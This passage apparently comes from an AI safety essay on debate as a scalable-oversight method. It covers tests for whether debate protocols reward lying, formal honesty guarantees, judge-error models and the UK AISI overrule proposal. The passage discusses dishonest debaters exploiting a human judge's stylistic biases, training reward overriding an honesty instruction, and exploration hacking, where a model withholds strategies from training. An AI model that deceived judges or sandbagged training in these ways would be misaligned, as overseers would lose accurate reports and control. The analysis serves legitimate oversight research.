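A designer needs a direct test to find out whether a particular debate favours the liar. The test uses one model, one judge, and questions with known answers, some of them held back for measurement. The experimenter trains the honest debater for a set number of steps against a fixed opponent and records how much its chance of winning rises. Starting again from the original models, the experimenter then trains the dishonest debater for the same number of steps against the fixed honest one. If the dishonest debater's chance of winning clearly rises more across repeated runs, the protocol has an exploitation gap.

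The starting point matters. The table below uses the contest model with b = 1 and assumes that training finds each debater's best choice. Gains are in log-odds.

| Judge's accuracy before training | Cost of style (honest, dishonest) | Honest debater's gain | Dishonest debater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 73% | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
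| 50% | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.47 | 1.33 |

In the top row, the dishonest debater gains more even though style is equally hard for both sides to add. This is because it starts behind, so adding style moves the debate closer to even, where each further unit changes the verdict most. An experimenter could mistake this larger gain for an exploitation gap. Choosing questions on which the debate is about even before training avoids the problem.

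The test also has to separate the effects of style and evidence, since training can improve both. One way is to rewrite the trained debaters' speeches in a neutral style, show them to the judge again, and attribute any gain from training that disappears to the wording.

The honest debater must also stay honest as it trains. Telling it to be truthful won't be enough, because Kenton and colleagues gave their critic such an instruction and found that the reward overrode it. The experimenter could separately ask the model whether it believes each statement and penalise it for those it doesn't believe. Without a check like this, the test compares two debaters that are both free to lie.

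Editing fixed arguments, as Liu and colleagues did, can't replace this test because it doesn't show how much padding each debater would add when trying to win. Adding the same padding to each side in turn measures b, the effect of one unit of style on the judge. In all four rows above, b is 1 for both debaters, so the judge would appear even-handed every time.

Kenton and colleagues ran about half of this test in an experiment that trained a critic against fixed solutions and rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict. The missing half is to train another critic on the same solutions for the same number of steps and reward it when the judge reaches the wrong verdict.

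Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar procedure to check for exploration hacking, in which a model might avoid trying some high-reward strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Developers would train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly fell, that would be evidence that it hadn't been avoiding such strategies.

### What the formal guarantees assume about the judge

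Theorists have tried to design debate rules under which lying gives a debater no advantage. Their proofs deal thoroughly with dishonest debaters but assume the human judge is always right.

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Guan and Hou tried to train, the prover earns a reward in each round only by spotting that the estimator's probability for one of the smaller claims is too high or too low. Suppose the prover hides one false claim among 1,024 and neither debater knows which it is. The estimator can give every claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

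Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this protocol can match, on average over many questions, a dishonest prover that uses comparable computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much change the conclusion. A true but unstable argument loses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.

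The human judges only the final round, but that round carries the largest reward. With a stability parameter of 4, the possible reward quadruples each round, so in the fifth round it is 256 times as large as in the first. This lets an honest prover recover whatever it lost earlier, but it also gives the human's mistakes the greatest weight.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob then has two options. He can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can use a weighted random draw to pick one of the smaller claims to examine in the same way. A human judges the last claim.

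Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are wrong, and have at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong one. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong entry would leave her without a majority, and Bob could win by pointing it out.

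With three levels like this, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running about 290 debates, each with one human judgment, gives a 99% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgments.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Bob doesn't have to find Alice's flaw or match her eloquence, because he can follow a formula for sampling.

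However, the protocol also rejects many true arguments. If an argument has 30 steps that must all be right, its sensitivity is 30, so under a limit of 4 an honest Alice loses unless she finds an argument with low enough sensitivity. Some of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied had about that many steps. Raising the limit to 30 would let such an argument through, but Bob might then have only a 1 in 30 chance of catching a lie at each level.

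Li and colleagues also prove that this number of human judgments is close to the minimum for any protocol that can only ask the human questions and read the answers. In the three-level example, a checker that is right 99% of the time would need roughly 60 human judgments. They conclude that doing better would require some knowledge of how the human reaches an answer.

In both protocols, the correct answer to the last question is defined as whatever the human says. If the human says yes to a false claim because Alice phrased it confidently, that claim counts as true in the mathematics. A reworded claim is a different question with its own correct answer. These protocols therefore close the gap that comes from hiding flaws in a long argument, but the gap in style can reappear in the last question, because Alice words it.

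### Letting one debater overrule the judge

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed a way to relax the assumption of a perfect judge. The proposal assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the human is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

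Suppose Alice's statement is false and would have won only because of the human's mistakes. The human makes mistakes on at most a fraction ε of all questions, so Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers, and Alice loses. If her statement is true, Bob will use the same power to undermine her argument. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still works whichever fraction ε of the questions is answered wrongly.

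Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so it is far too long to write down. The proposal uses a copy of Bob in its place:

1. The debate starts from a question, and the experimenter saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. Asking Cliff whether to reject a question shows whether Bob's rule marks it. The experimenter resets Cliff to the saved state after each query, so his answers can't depend on earlier ones.
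3. The experimenter draws random questions and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many. If the limit is 1% and Cliff rejects 3%, a sample of 1,000 questions will contain about 30 rejections instead of 10.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can replace the human's answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has to work out his whole strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard, and the proposal has no solution for this yet. It's also unclear how well the idea works for debaters with limited computing power.

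The main unsolved difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction should cover. It could cover the questions people normally receive, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that are a tiny part of that set. A human who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong on all of these, and no one could tell from the 99% figure.

This choice can also give Bob too much power. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice needs a majority of 100 judgments, 80 of which favour her. Bob has to overturn 30. If each of these questions makes up 0.1% of all ordinary questions, that uses 3%, more than he may mark. If each makes up 0.01%, he can overturn all 80 and use only 0.8%. In a similar example from a comment on the proposal, Bob overrules every answer relevant to the computer program under debate because those answers are a tiny share of all possible ones.

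The other choice is the questions that trained debaters ask. Designers can observe these, so they know the distribution. But they would still have to assume that the human is nearly always right on them, and training may have selected these questions because the human gets them wrong.

Setting ε is difficult for similar reasons, since researchers often have no correct answers to compare with. Replies to the proposal suggest giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and using their answers as the standard. They also suggest raising ε until the system stops doing useful work and then lowering it a little, but this chooses ε for usefulness, not safety. The proposal also works better for a judge who is nearly always right than for one with a general preference for length, who could be wrong on far more than a few per cent of questions.

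In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a related idea without a second debater, objecting that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. In one version of their method, a single model proves to a checker that a long computation involving human judgments came out as claimed. The checker tests only a few judgments, which is enough because a small share of wrong judgments wouldn't change the result. They measure that share over the judgments the computation itself uses, so they don't have to choose between ordinary and induced questions.

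One suggestion is to make tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority errs about 6% of the time. But if the same confident phrasing misleads all five whenever it misleads one, the majority still errs 20% of the time.

### Errors that people share

The difference between independent and shared mistakes is central to the 2025 safety case. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so only systematic errors concern them. They say developers would have to show that the systematic error in human judgments is limited and that the model trained to imitate those judgments adds only limited systematic error.

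To measure systematic error in judges' verdicts, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. Good results there might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers could check whether judges show known biases, but that would miss unknown ones. No one knows how low the error has to be, either. The safety case therefore covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, where Buhl and colleagues expect less systematic bias. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

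They are tentatively optimistic about improving it, for instance by giving judges better tools. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to misjudge. This would help an honest debater whose opponent relies on such claims, but a dishonest one could try to block sound evidence. Designers would probably have to decide before the debate which types of claim can be blocked.

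*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that splitting up a problem may not always produce questions that people can judge. Current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. In AI safety research, experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

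The paper also points out that pieces of evidence can share the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a model is safe. The odds rise 1,024-fold if the studies are independent, but the increase may be closer to twofold if all ten rest on one assumption. A judge can wrongly treat the studies as independent even if nobody lies. The 99-paper example has the same weakness, because the protocol treats a majority of correct, supporting papers as settling the question.

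The paper proposes measuring such errors with tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, treating the expert's answer as the truth. Researchers could then test how much a protocol helps the non-expert. The paper also proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, helped by other agents, tries to find them.
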